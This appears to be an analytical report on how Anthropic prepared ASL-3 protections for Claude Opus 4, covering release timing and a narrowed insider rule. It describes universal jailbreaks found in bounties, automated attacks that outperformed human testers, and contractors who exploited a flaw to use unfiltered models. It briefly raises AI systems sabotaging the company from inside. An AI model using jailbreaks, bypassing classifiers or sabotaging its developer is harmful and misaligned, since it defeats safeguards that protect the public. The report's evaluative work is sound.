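Departments with different managers and priorities handled these tasks, and the people involved had different views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thought much of the achievement was getting them all to work toward the same goal.

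Anthropic's figures for repairing the system also suggest that training the classifiers was not the slowest part. Anthropic reported that it could retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak in 30–40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, but that deploying it could take days. These times are for updating an existing system, so they are weak evidence of how long the first version took.

Work on the protections continued after launch. Anthropic had to keep paying the running costs and reducing wrongful refusals, and in January 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) presented a more efficient successor to the original classifiers.

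### Building the security controls

The security work is harder to date because Anthropic published a plan and a result but very little about the steps between them. The October 2024 plan listed 17 groups of measures. It includes most of the controls that Anthropic highlighted in May 2025, but one important control is missing.

| Control | October 2024 plan | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Listed | In place |
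| Only approved software on staff devices | Listed | In place |
| Checks on where software builds come from | Listed | In place |
| Decoys that expose intruders | Listed, including fake model weights | In place |
| Central security logs and automatic alerts | Listed | In place |
| Stricter review of sensitive code changes | Partly listed | In place |
| Limits on outbound data | Not listed | "Preliminary" |

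Of these controls, the approval rule has the longest documented history. After the July 2023 discussion, Anthropic described it in May 2024 as one of its main areas of focus, included it in the October 2024 plan and reported it as working in May 2025. By then, employees asking for approval also had to use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic's confirmation came about 22 months after the public discussion, but the rule may have been in operation long before that, so the actual lead time could be much shorter.

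A plausible reason for slow progress on controls like this one is that a research company has to rearrange much of its work so that staff can do without constant access to the weights, even though the technology for two-person approval is well established. In May 2024 Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to change every aspect of its employees' daily work. Its security team had already spent significant time working with researchers to find controls that would not slow them down too much.

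The limits on outbound data, which slow the theft of model weights, were the least mature of the highlighted controls at launch. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second it would take almost four months, which would give the security team much more time to notice. The protection therefore depends on how low the limit is, and Anthropic has not published its limit.

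Lowering the limit takes time because the company must first learn which large transfers are legitimate. Anthropic called this a benefit of the work because it forced staff to understand how data was leaving its systems. But it expected theft before detection to become very difficult only "over time". In the launch announcement, it again called the limits preliminary and listed them among the controls it would keep improving.

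Anthropic may have started work on this control after October 2024, in which case it got a first version running in at most 219 days. But it could already have been working on the limits by then, because the October plan was a high-level summary that left out sensitive details.

Other security work was also unfinished at launch. Anthropic planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, automate more of its checks and bring in outside experts more often. The controls may still have met the standard, but these plans make it difficult to give a single date for when the security work was complete.

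### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic has not published start or finish dates for individual controls, the staff time or money it spent on ASL-3, or any internal deadline for having the protections ready. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 12 to 20 months went on difficult work and how much passed while staff were busy with other priorities.

Even the number of new controls is unclear. The full activation report refers to "more than 100 new controls", but the shorter announcement mentions more than 100 different controls without calling them new. This affects any estimate of preparation time, because building 100 controls from scratch takes much longer than adding some to a programme that already has most of them.

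The staffing figures don't show how long preparation took either. The share of employees in security and related work was about 8% in May 2024 and 5.2% at activation. The number of security staff may still have risen if the company grew quickly enough, and the two figures may not cover the same roles. Without headcounts, nobody outside Anthropic can convert these percentages into years of work.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how quickly Anthropic could have finished, since the dates show only how long it took. A company that expected to need the protections in three months would presumably have moved people from other projects and accepted cruder measures. An emergency version might have resembled the earlier prototype, which protected strongly against jailbreaks but refused so many requests that customers would have left.

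### Did the policy drive the work?

Anthropic intended the RSP partly as what *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls "an internal forcing function", meaning a commitment that makes a company do work it might otherwise put off. Karnofsky believes this worked for the misuse protections. He thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP, and that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the RSP.

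Some evidence from the time supports this. In January 2025, before Anthropic had decided to activate ASL-3, Sharma and colleagues noted that they had done their research as part of the company's RSP commitments.

Karnofsky's explanation is mainly about coordination. Everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly committed to this goal, so a team that got in the way could expect objections and possibly a complaint to senior managers. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the protections and met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic also wanted to show its board and the public in writing that it had met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the resulting report and found that writing it showed the company its main weaknesses. When someone later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain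 the change in the next update.

Karnofsky doubts whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects deserved so much of the company's attention, and he calls the effect on security mixed. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work. But the policy also concentrated that work on protecting weights, especially on the outbound data limits, possibly at the expense of many smaller, less exciting improvements. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

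Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to preparing for ASL-4. People understood that standard to require protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, the time Anthropic took to prepare for ASL-3 is a poor guide to how long much harder safeguards would take, since it finished partly because staff could see how to meet the standard.

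Karnofsky has a stake in this account, since he helped develop the idea behind the RSP and led the 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic also describes the forcing function as a past success. We can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that lacked the policy, and the company had other reasons to build good classifiers, including its reputation and its customers' interests. Still, his explanation fits the evidence that much of the difficulty was in coordinating departments, and he is open about what went badly.

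The ASL-3 preparation cannot show whether a public goal would have been enough on its own, because throughout it staff also faced the possibility that Anthropic would have to hold back a model if they missed the goal. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal that leaders supported, and less from the threat of a delayed release. His view suits the 2026 policy, which dropped the general commitment to delay models until the safeguards are ready.

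## Did the release of Claude Opus 4 slip?

Nobody has documented a delay to Claude Opus 4 caused by its ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic has not published its internal schedule, and the public evidence is too coarse to rule out a delay of a week or two.

A release slip is the delay between the day a model is otherwise ready and the day its safeguards are ready. It equals the lead time, which is how long the safeguards take to prepare, minus the warning time, which is how long before the model is otherwise ready that work on them starts. If the safeguards are ready first, the slip is zero. The lead time for ASL-3 was probably between 12 and 20 months. Calculating the slip also requires the date on which Anthropic could have launched Opus 4 if the model had needed only ASL-2, and that date is missing.

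### Target dates before the launch

The earliest public date connected with the launch is 3 April 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced its first developer conference, Code with Claude, for 22 May. The company promised workshops and sessions with its executives but did not promise a new model. Opus 4 came out on the day of the conference.

In mid-May the technology news site The Information reported that new versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were "set to come out in the upcoming weeks". Its sources were two people who had used them, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2025), a newsletter post written a few days before Google's developer conference. On the morning of 22 May, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had told the public to expect an announcement that day, with a livestream at 9:30 am Pacific time.

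So Anthropic met every date that outsiders knew about. This is weaker evidence that the release didn't slip than it sounds, because all of these dates come from the seven weeks before the launch. By April the company would have had a good idea of when the classifiers and security controls would be ready, and it could have chosen a conference date that allowed for them.

The conference could also have hidden a delay in another way. If Opus 4 was ready in early May and Anthropic wanted to launch it on stage, Anthropic would have held it until 22 May anyway, and the safeguards team could have used the extra time without delaying the release.

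Anthropic had missed an older target. In 2024 it said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus that year, but it never did. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Startup Anthropic Set To Roll Out More Powerful Opus Model*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from launch day, reports that chief product officer Mike Krieger said the model was not a big enough step up from the company's Sonnet model. He also said Anthropic had trained large models internally and used them for other purposes. The story calls the Opus update "long-delayed", but it attributes the delay to disappointing performance and does not mention safeguards.

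That earlier delay probably helped the safeguards team. Anthropic was already working on ASL-3 in May 2024, so each month without a new Opus model added to the warning time. If the company had produced a much more capable Opus in late 2024, the classifiers would still have been a prototype with a refusal rate too high for commercial use, and Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice between delaying the release and using a crude interim measure.

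### Did anyone warn that ASL-3 might hold the model back?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, came closest to warning of a delay. Earlier in May, while the company was still finalising its safety measures, he told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers," and added, "We're trying to be proactively prepared." The work was therefore unfinished at most a few weeks before launch, and Kaplan knew it could affect customers, but he did not say that it had changed the schedule.

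A Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei dated 19 May similarly reported that Anthropic expected to reach ASL-3 soon, "perhaps imminently", and had already begun to strengthen its safeguards. It also said that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fallen behind its projected timelines for its most expensive models. It did not link these delays to safeguards, and the other three companies had no ASL-3 Standard to meet.

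Other late activity suggests that Anthropic finished the safeguards shortly before launch. It amended its security standard eight days before launch, and its bug bounty on the new classifiers was due to close four days before. According to Perrigo, the bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak by launch day, and Anthropic patched it and paid the finder $25,000. A late discovery like this could plausibly delay a release, since Anthropic said that deploying a retrained classifier could take days. However, Perrigo does not say when the researcher found the jailbreak, and teams working towards a fixed date often finish just before it.

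It is also unclear when the protections became a condition of the launch. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic did not say what had triggered the move to ASL-3. A decision in early March would have given the company more than two months to plan, while one in late April would have left much less time and made a delay more likely.

### The economic incentive to be ready

Anthropic argues that its policy gives it an economic reason to build safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if the policy stopped it from releasing new models. Kaplan's comment about customers fits this argument. Claude brought in more than $2 billion a year at the time, or about $38 million a week. Most of that revenue would have continued during a delay, since the older models would have stayed on sale. The bigger danger was that customers would move to a competitor with a better model.

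The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A company that expects to lose money by being late will start earlier, and Anthropic did start early. But the same expectation gives a company that judges its own readiness, as Anthropic did, a reason to declare its safeguards ready too soon.

This also makes an on-time release hard to interpret. Opus 4 would have launched on schedule either if the incentive had worked as Anthropic describes or if the company had never been willing to hold the model back. The best evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay comes from the model before Opus 4.

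### The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons without the right safeguards. The staff who test for such dangers were working with outside biosecurity experts, and offered to go without sleep to finish in 72 hours. Amodei recalled telling them that they would not do a good job if they did that.

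The tests took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2, a little later than planned. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. At the time, Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

Anthropic was waiting for test results rather than for safeguards, so this was not a release slip in the strict sense. It still matters for Opus 4 because it shows that Anthropic would postpone a commercially important launch over its policy, at least by several days, and that such a delay can stay out of public view. Bloomberg Businessweek's account appeared about three months later, and only because Amodei and others talked to a reporter.

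The precautionary activation may also have saved time. Anthropic had to wait for test results that cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ASL-2 before releasing it. For Opus 4, the stronger safeguards were ready, so once Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4, it could launch the model without determining whether it had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Without ASL-3, the release might have been delayed for a long time, since Anthropic was still uncertain about the underlying risk nine months later.

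### How the wait for Opus 4 compares with other releases

The table lists Anthropic's main releases from March 2024 to early February 2026. It leaves out the smaller Haiku models released on their own.

| Release | Date | Days since previous release | Standard at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 family | 4 March 2024 | – | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 124 | ASL-2 |
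| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | ASL-3 for Opus 4, ASL-2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | ASL-3 |

The 87-day interval before Opus 4 is shorter than any earlier interval in the table and longer than any later one. Anthropic seems to have been gradually releasing models faster, with no visible pause in May 2025. The late release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly shortened the interval before Opus 4, but even with another week added, that interval would still be the shortest up to that point.

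The later intervals are an imperfect comparison because a small update should take less time than a new generation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases More Powerful AI Model Ahead of GPT-5 Launch* (2025) describes Opus 4.1 as part of a shift towards more incremental improvements alongside larger releases.

The intervals are very different if only Opus models are counted. Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, while the next three Opus releases followed at intervals of 75, 111 and 73 days. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says Its New AI Model Is Better at Coding, Office Work* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases New Model That's Adept at Financial Research* (2026) described the last two as new versions of Anthropic's most powerful model. Krieger's explanation for dropping Claude 3.5 Opus accounts for much of the 444-day gap, so the gap doesn't by itself show that Opus 4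 was delayed by many months. It is also too long to show whether the release slipped by a few weeks in spring 2025.

### Why a short delay would not show

The known delay of about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be detected from the release dates alone. The interval that includes the delay was 125 days long, and the previous interval was 124 days.

The same applies to Opus 4, whose release interval would not have looked strange even if it had been two weeks or a month shorter. If Anthropic delayed the model by two weeks, the interval would otherwise have been 73 days, the same as for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic delayed it by a month, the interval would otherwise have been about as long as the one before Opus 4.5.

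The training data gives a better limit on how long Opus 4 could have been waiting. In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on public web data "as of March 2025", so some of the training must have happened in March or later. The launch came 82 days after 1 March, so Anthropic had at most that long to finish training, teach the model to be helpful and safe, test the final version and let early customers try it. A two-month slip would have left about three weeks for all of this, which is hard to believe, but a slip of one or two weeks would fit easily.

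The joint launch of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is also some evidence against a long delay. Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, so Anthropic could have released it as soon as it was ready, even if the classifiers were not. Given the competitive pressure, Anthropic would probably have released Sonnet 4 first if Opus 4 had faced a long wait. But it might have held Sonnet 4 for a week or two to have a bigger launch.

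Early preparation makes a slip even harder to detect. Suppose Anthropic's managers learned in March that the classifiers would be ready in mid-May, and scheduled the launch for 22 May. If the model could have been ready on 8 May, the safeguards would have delayed the release by two weeks. Yet nobody would have missed a deadline, and most employees might not have thought the release was late.

Safeguards can also delay a release by slowing the work that leads up to it. Engineers who connect classifiers to Anthropic's products can't spend the same hours on the next model, and researchers work more slowly if they need a colleague's approval to use the weights. This kind of delay would push back the date the model was ready, so it would not count as a slip under the definition used here. But it could matter more for the pace of AI development than a few days between finishing a model and releasing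 it.

Anthropic's silence is also weak evidence that there was no delay, since the company does sometimes publicise its delays. In November 2026, Amodei announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But that announcement came after another year and a half of debate about the pace of AI, and in early 2025 Anthropic did not announce the week it lost on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

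The simplest reading of the evidence is that the release of Claude Opus 4 did not slip. Nothing on the public record rules out a slip of up to a few weeks, but a slip of two months or more is very unlikely.

### What the protections cost to run

Whether or not ASL-3 delayed Opus 4, it added burdens that continued after the launch, of which computation is the easiest to measure. The improved research version of the classifiers had added 23.7% to computation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the production version's expected overhead only as "moderate". Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says the classifiers increase the cost of running models by about 5%, according to a summary by Longport. At that rate, they would add about $5 million for every $100 million Anthropic spent on serving a protected model.

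The 5% figure is the better guide to how much compute ASL-3 added in practice, but the fall from 23.7% does not mean that the method became almost five times as efficient. The production classifiers were smaller than the research ones and guarded different models. The same classifier also adds proportionally less compute to a large model than to a small one.

The cost was also likely to fall further. Cunningham and colleagues' more efficient classifiers, also from January 2026, work in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The first stage can use the main model's internal activity, which the system computes anyway. The researchers reported that this design needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read every exchange in full. That is a comparison with their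 own baseline, so Anthropic's bill did not necessarily fall by the same factor.

The classifiers also block some legitimate requests by mistake. The 0.38-point rise in refusals in the research tests means about one extra refusal per 260 conversations. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the protections might "occasionally affect legitimate queries" but gave no rate in its announcement. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on real traffic for their newer system.

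Anthropic kept the refusal rate low partly by targeting a narrow set of misuses, which is a sensible way to limit the burden on users. Kaplan told TIME that some biological weapons could kill people but probably not cause a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse. It wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious".

Averages also hide differences between users. Most people never ask Claude about dangerous pathogens, so they would rarely notice the classifiers, but a virologist or vaccine researcher might run into them regularly. Exemptions for vetted organisations help these researchers but take up staff time at Anthropic. Exempt accounts are also tempting targets, because an attacker who took one over would face weaker protection.

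Staff time was probably the largest cost and is the hardest to estimate. In the system card, Anthropic called the safeguards "significant investments" in deployment protections and security, but it has not published the staff hours spent on them. Anthropic would also have needed many of its security staff even without ASL-3. The known jailbreak rewards from the February 2025 challenge and the later bounty total $80,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of staff time.

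In February 2026, Anthropic called the costs of ASL-3 reasonable but gave no figures, so this is only the company's own judgement. It is believable, because adding 5% to running costs is modest for a business whose revenue had doubled in four months, and because Anthropic kept the protections for later models when it could have argued for removing them. The costs may not be reasonable for a smaller developer, which would have to spread the same engineering work over far fewer customers.

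### Later models under ASL-3

Anthropic also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. It did not have to implement the standard from scratch for any of them, because the classifiers and security controls could carry over. Staff still had to test the safeguards with each new model and keep the classifiers up to date, but this was much less work than the original preparation.

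Preparing early proved useful for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2, but four months later Sonnet 4.5 launched under ASL-3, only 55 days after Opus 4.1. If Anthropic had started preparing only when a Sonnet model needed the protections, the delay could have been long and very visible.

So most of the preparation time was needed only once, to reach a new standard. Later models can skip that work only while the existing safeguards are strong enough for them, and in 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its more capable Mythos-class models.

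## Did Anthropic meet the standard, or narrow it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on time partly by finishing the protections it had promised and partly by promising less. Its protections against misuse were substantial, but they had a large gap that the company did not close for eleven months. Eight days before the launch, it also reduced the standard's security requirements.

### The change to the insider rule

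The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of model weights by Anthropic's own employees, but a footnote excludes some of them. The exclusion was fairly narrow in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic replaced it with a much wider one in version 2.2.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic will reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
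| Insiders outside the standard | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Sophisticated insiders, and state-compromised insiders |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has access to systems that process weights, or can request it |
| When protection will improve | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for "higher security levels" |

The old wording excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. The standard therefore covered an angry engineer who had access to the weights and was acting alone, but the new wording excludes that engineer.

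The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access to the weights, not skill. It includes an employee of average ability who is allowed to request an hour's access, but classes a brilliant hacker in the sales department as basic. The main text of the standard did not change and still lists "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic must guard against.

On its policy updates page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Whether it was minor depends on how many employees can get access, but Anthropic has not published that number or explained which systems "process model weights". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who drew attention to the change the day after the launch, guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a restricted and trusted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

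Anthropic kept its rule that a second person must approve access to weights, which applies to the employees whom version 2.2 excludes. Its October 2024 plan also included an insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks and tools that let researchers work without touching the weights directly. Employees with access therefore still faced obstacles, but after the amendment Anthropic no longer had to show that those obstacles were good enough.

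### Were Anthropic's reasons good?

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog at the end of version 2.2. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The relatively few employees who could steal the weights would not change this risk much. For AI R&D-4, the lower research automation threshold, Anthropic wrote that the main danger was AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

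The argument about weapons is reasonable, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for it. But he pointed out that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to many other people. He also doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised criminals, who remain in scope, if it did not have to be robust to insiders. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, though the two-person rule helps because one hijacked account is not enough to get access.

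The argument about research automation is weaker. The policy requires protection against theft at AI R&D-4, which is odd if theft hardly matters at that threshold. Greenblatt argued that it matters a lot there, because a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job could speed up a less careful developer. ASL-3 security also has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which involves dramatically faster AI progress. The amendment therefore loosened the rules for models far more capable than Opus 4.

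### Was Anthropic in breach before 14 May?

Greenblatt's more serious concern was that Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy before it changed the rule. ASL-3 security became mandatory once Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. If that happened before 14 May, the old footnote applied. If Anthropic's controls already satisfied the old footnote, it is hard to see why it needed a new one. Greenblatt suspected that the controls satisfied only the new footnote.

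He also listed ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within the rules:

- Anthropic may have met the old bar with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. For instance, it could have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- An extra security assessment, beyond what the policy required, may have found a weakness at the last minute. Anthropic could then have relied on temporary measures until it amended the rule.
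- Anthropic may have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean the company made the decision within eight days of the release. Delaying the tests until the bar was lower would have been especially bad.

The policy allowed interim measures, so the first two explanations would have been legitimate. Anthropic had to share its plan for them only with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An outsider therefore could not have told whether Anthropic used approved interim measures or fell short of the standard.

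The third explanation is harder to believe. Anthropic began preparing to protect this model some time after February, and its chief scientist discussed the protections with a journalist earlier in May. But the company has not published the date of its decision, so this explanation remains possible.

In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it considered these insiders a small part of the risk. It did not say why it made the change eight days before a launch, or whether it had met the standard as previously worded.

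Karnofsky's account of the disagreement among staff suggests another possibility, that people at Anthropic had never agreed on what the old rule meant. Some wanted to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, a standard Karnofsky considered unrealistic. Others believed the company had never aimed that high, and Karnofsky thinks it probably meets their lower standard even without its limits on outbound data.

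Under the policy, if the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the text in the next update. The 14 May amendment could have been such a clarification.

This is a plausible account of what staff thought, but the old footnote was not very ambiguous on this point. It explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised, so the staff who aimed for the higher bar had the more natural reading. The main doubt comes from the promise to reduce "most" insider risk, which implies that some would remain.

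The disagreement also affects whether the release of Opus 4 stayed on schedule. If the lower bar was always the right one, the amendment changed little and the security work was ready on time. If the higher bar was right, Karnofsky's judgement implies that Anthropic could not have met it by May 2025. Anthropic would then have had to adopt interim measures, delay the release or change the rule, and it changed the rule. The release therefore appears to have stayed on schedule only under the amended standard.

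Greenblatt wrote that a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would not be a big deal, and that other companies had made worse security commitments. He was more troubled that outsiders could not find out whether one had happened.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping another commitment. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he quoted the company's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic was now applying ASL-3 to a model, but he could find no public definition of ASL-4 in its policy.

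An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee made the same point in an online discussion, calling Lovely's claim false and noting that the company had tested Opus 4 against the thresholds before release.

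Both sides were partly right, because "defining ASL-4" can mean several things:

- **The thresholds**, which are the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Anthropic had defined these, as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5.
- **The warning tests.** In 2023 Anthropic had specifically promised to define evaluations for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It did test Opus 4 against the higher thresholds, but by then it had withdrawn the promise to define the tests in advance.
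- **The safeguards**, which are what Anthropic would have to do once a model crossed a threshold. It had left those for CBRN-4 to a future update. For AI R&D-5 it set a minimum of security against theft by states, without specifying how to achieve it.

The employee mistakenly named AI R&D-4 as one of the ASL-4 thresholds in the reply, which shows how confusing the labels had become. AI R&D-4 does not require ASL-4.

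Anthropic's defence also depends on the older use of ASL as a label for models, under which describing the dangerous abilities partly defined ASL-4. In the newer use, ASL is a label for safeguards, and Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 in that sense when it launched Opus 4. It could still conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, because that conclusion depends on the thresholds.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its predefined tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch, it explicitly withdrew its commitment to define the next level's evaluations, saying that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment added unnecessary complexity. Anthropic stated the withdrawal openly in the policy's changelog but left it out of the summary on its updates page. Lovely, whose headline called the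 change quiet, later corrected his article to acknowledge that Anthropic had discussed it in a document linked from that page. Anthropic had also warned at the start of the 2023 policy that the framework would "evolve over time".

The change still mattered, because it removed a time buffer. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have worked out how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it trained an ASL-3 one. Under version 2.2, it had to describe the safeguards for a threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. The ASL-3 protections took at least a year to prepare. If Anthropic described the next set at the last permitted moment, it would have to build them very quickly or hold the model back.

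Anthropic never published the promised update to version 2.2. That version was still in force when the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

### Did the misuse protections meet the standard?

Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that the Deployment Standard's robustness requirement could reasonably be read in several ways. It chose a largely qualitative reading that required it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to block every path or stop every attack, because it judged them too burdensome for the safety they added.

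This is a sensible way to run a safeguards programme, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had succeeded. A standard of "significant obstacles" is also much easier to meet than the word "robust" suggests.

The report gives a rough idea of how much failure Anthropic would accept. Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. It thought this was tolerable because an attacker would need help over weeks or months, and because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

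The evidence for that last point is decent. In the public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic compared successful jailbreaks with answers from a model without safeguards, scoring both on how many relevant details they contained. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as high on average, but on one question they scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so the average probably understates what a determined attacker could get.

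Anthropic's tests of the classifiers it was preparing for release produced these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Anthropic's own biology uplift trial | 100% blocked |
| Harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% blocked |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions | 72.3% blocked |
| WMDP, a public set of proxy questions about dangerous knowledge | 64.6% blocked |
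| Later attacks from an earlier bounty, after training on the first half | Success rate down from 11% to 0.53% |

The two lower figures are less worrying than they look, because both public question sets leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them. The last result supports Anthropic's claim that it could fix weaknesses quickly, but the retraining also raised the rate at which a set of advanced biology questions was wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%.

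The human testing was less reassuring than the automated results. Anthropic's bounty and other trial attacks turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, at least one of them universal, and Anthropic had a remedy for each. This is compatible with the standard, which calls for quick repair as well as strong defences, but it means the case for compliance relied on Anthropic finding new attacks before criminals did.

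A clearer weakness was that the classifiers at launch covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds in CBRN-3. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model still had its ordinary safety training, which most jailbreaks can defeat. Anthropic interpreted the standard as allowing this because it considered biological weapons the most likely path to catastrophe. But the standard concerns misuse of "the capability in question", so on a literal reading the protection was incomplete.

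Later results suggest that outside testers missed a lot. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who took part in its bounties between April and September. The automated system beat the best human entry on 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

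This comparison does not show that the classifiers fail often, because Anthropic published no success rates for it, but it does make the bounty results weaker evidence of robustness. In 2025 Anthropic argued that a lone attacker was unlikely to find a jailbreak well before the whole community of testers did, but an attacker with an automated system comparable to Anthropic's might. Anthropic can use its own system to find weaknesses first, but it now states that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

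### The contractors without classifiers

The strongest evidence that Anthropic did not fully meet the standard is that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

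The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached Anthropic's review systems. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these firms could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

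The standard allows weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls give equivalent assurance. The policy's examples include vetting, monitoring and keeping logs. These contractors had weak vetting, and nobody was monitoring their traffic. It is hard to see how this could meet the standard, and the gap dates from the month Anthropic declared the standard met. In the safeguards report, the company had also promised to check that its protections worked consistently across its products.

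The actual harm was probably small. Anthropic had a Claude model review everything the contractors typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised trial attacks. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the trial attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other such problems were now more likely to exist, and raised its published assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

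In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

These failures make the misuse record look different from what the safeguards report suggested. Anthropic put most of its effort into making the classifiers hard to fool, and they improved a lot, but it gave too little attention to whether they were switched on everywhere.

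### Did the security controls meet the standard?

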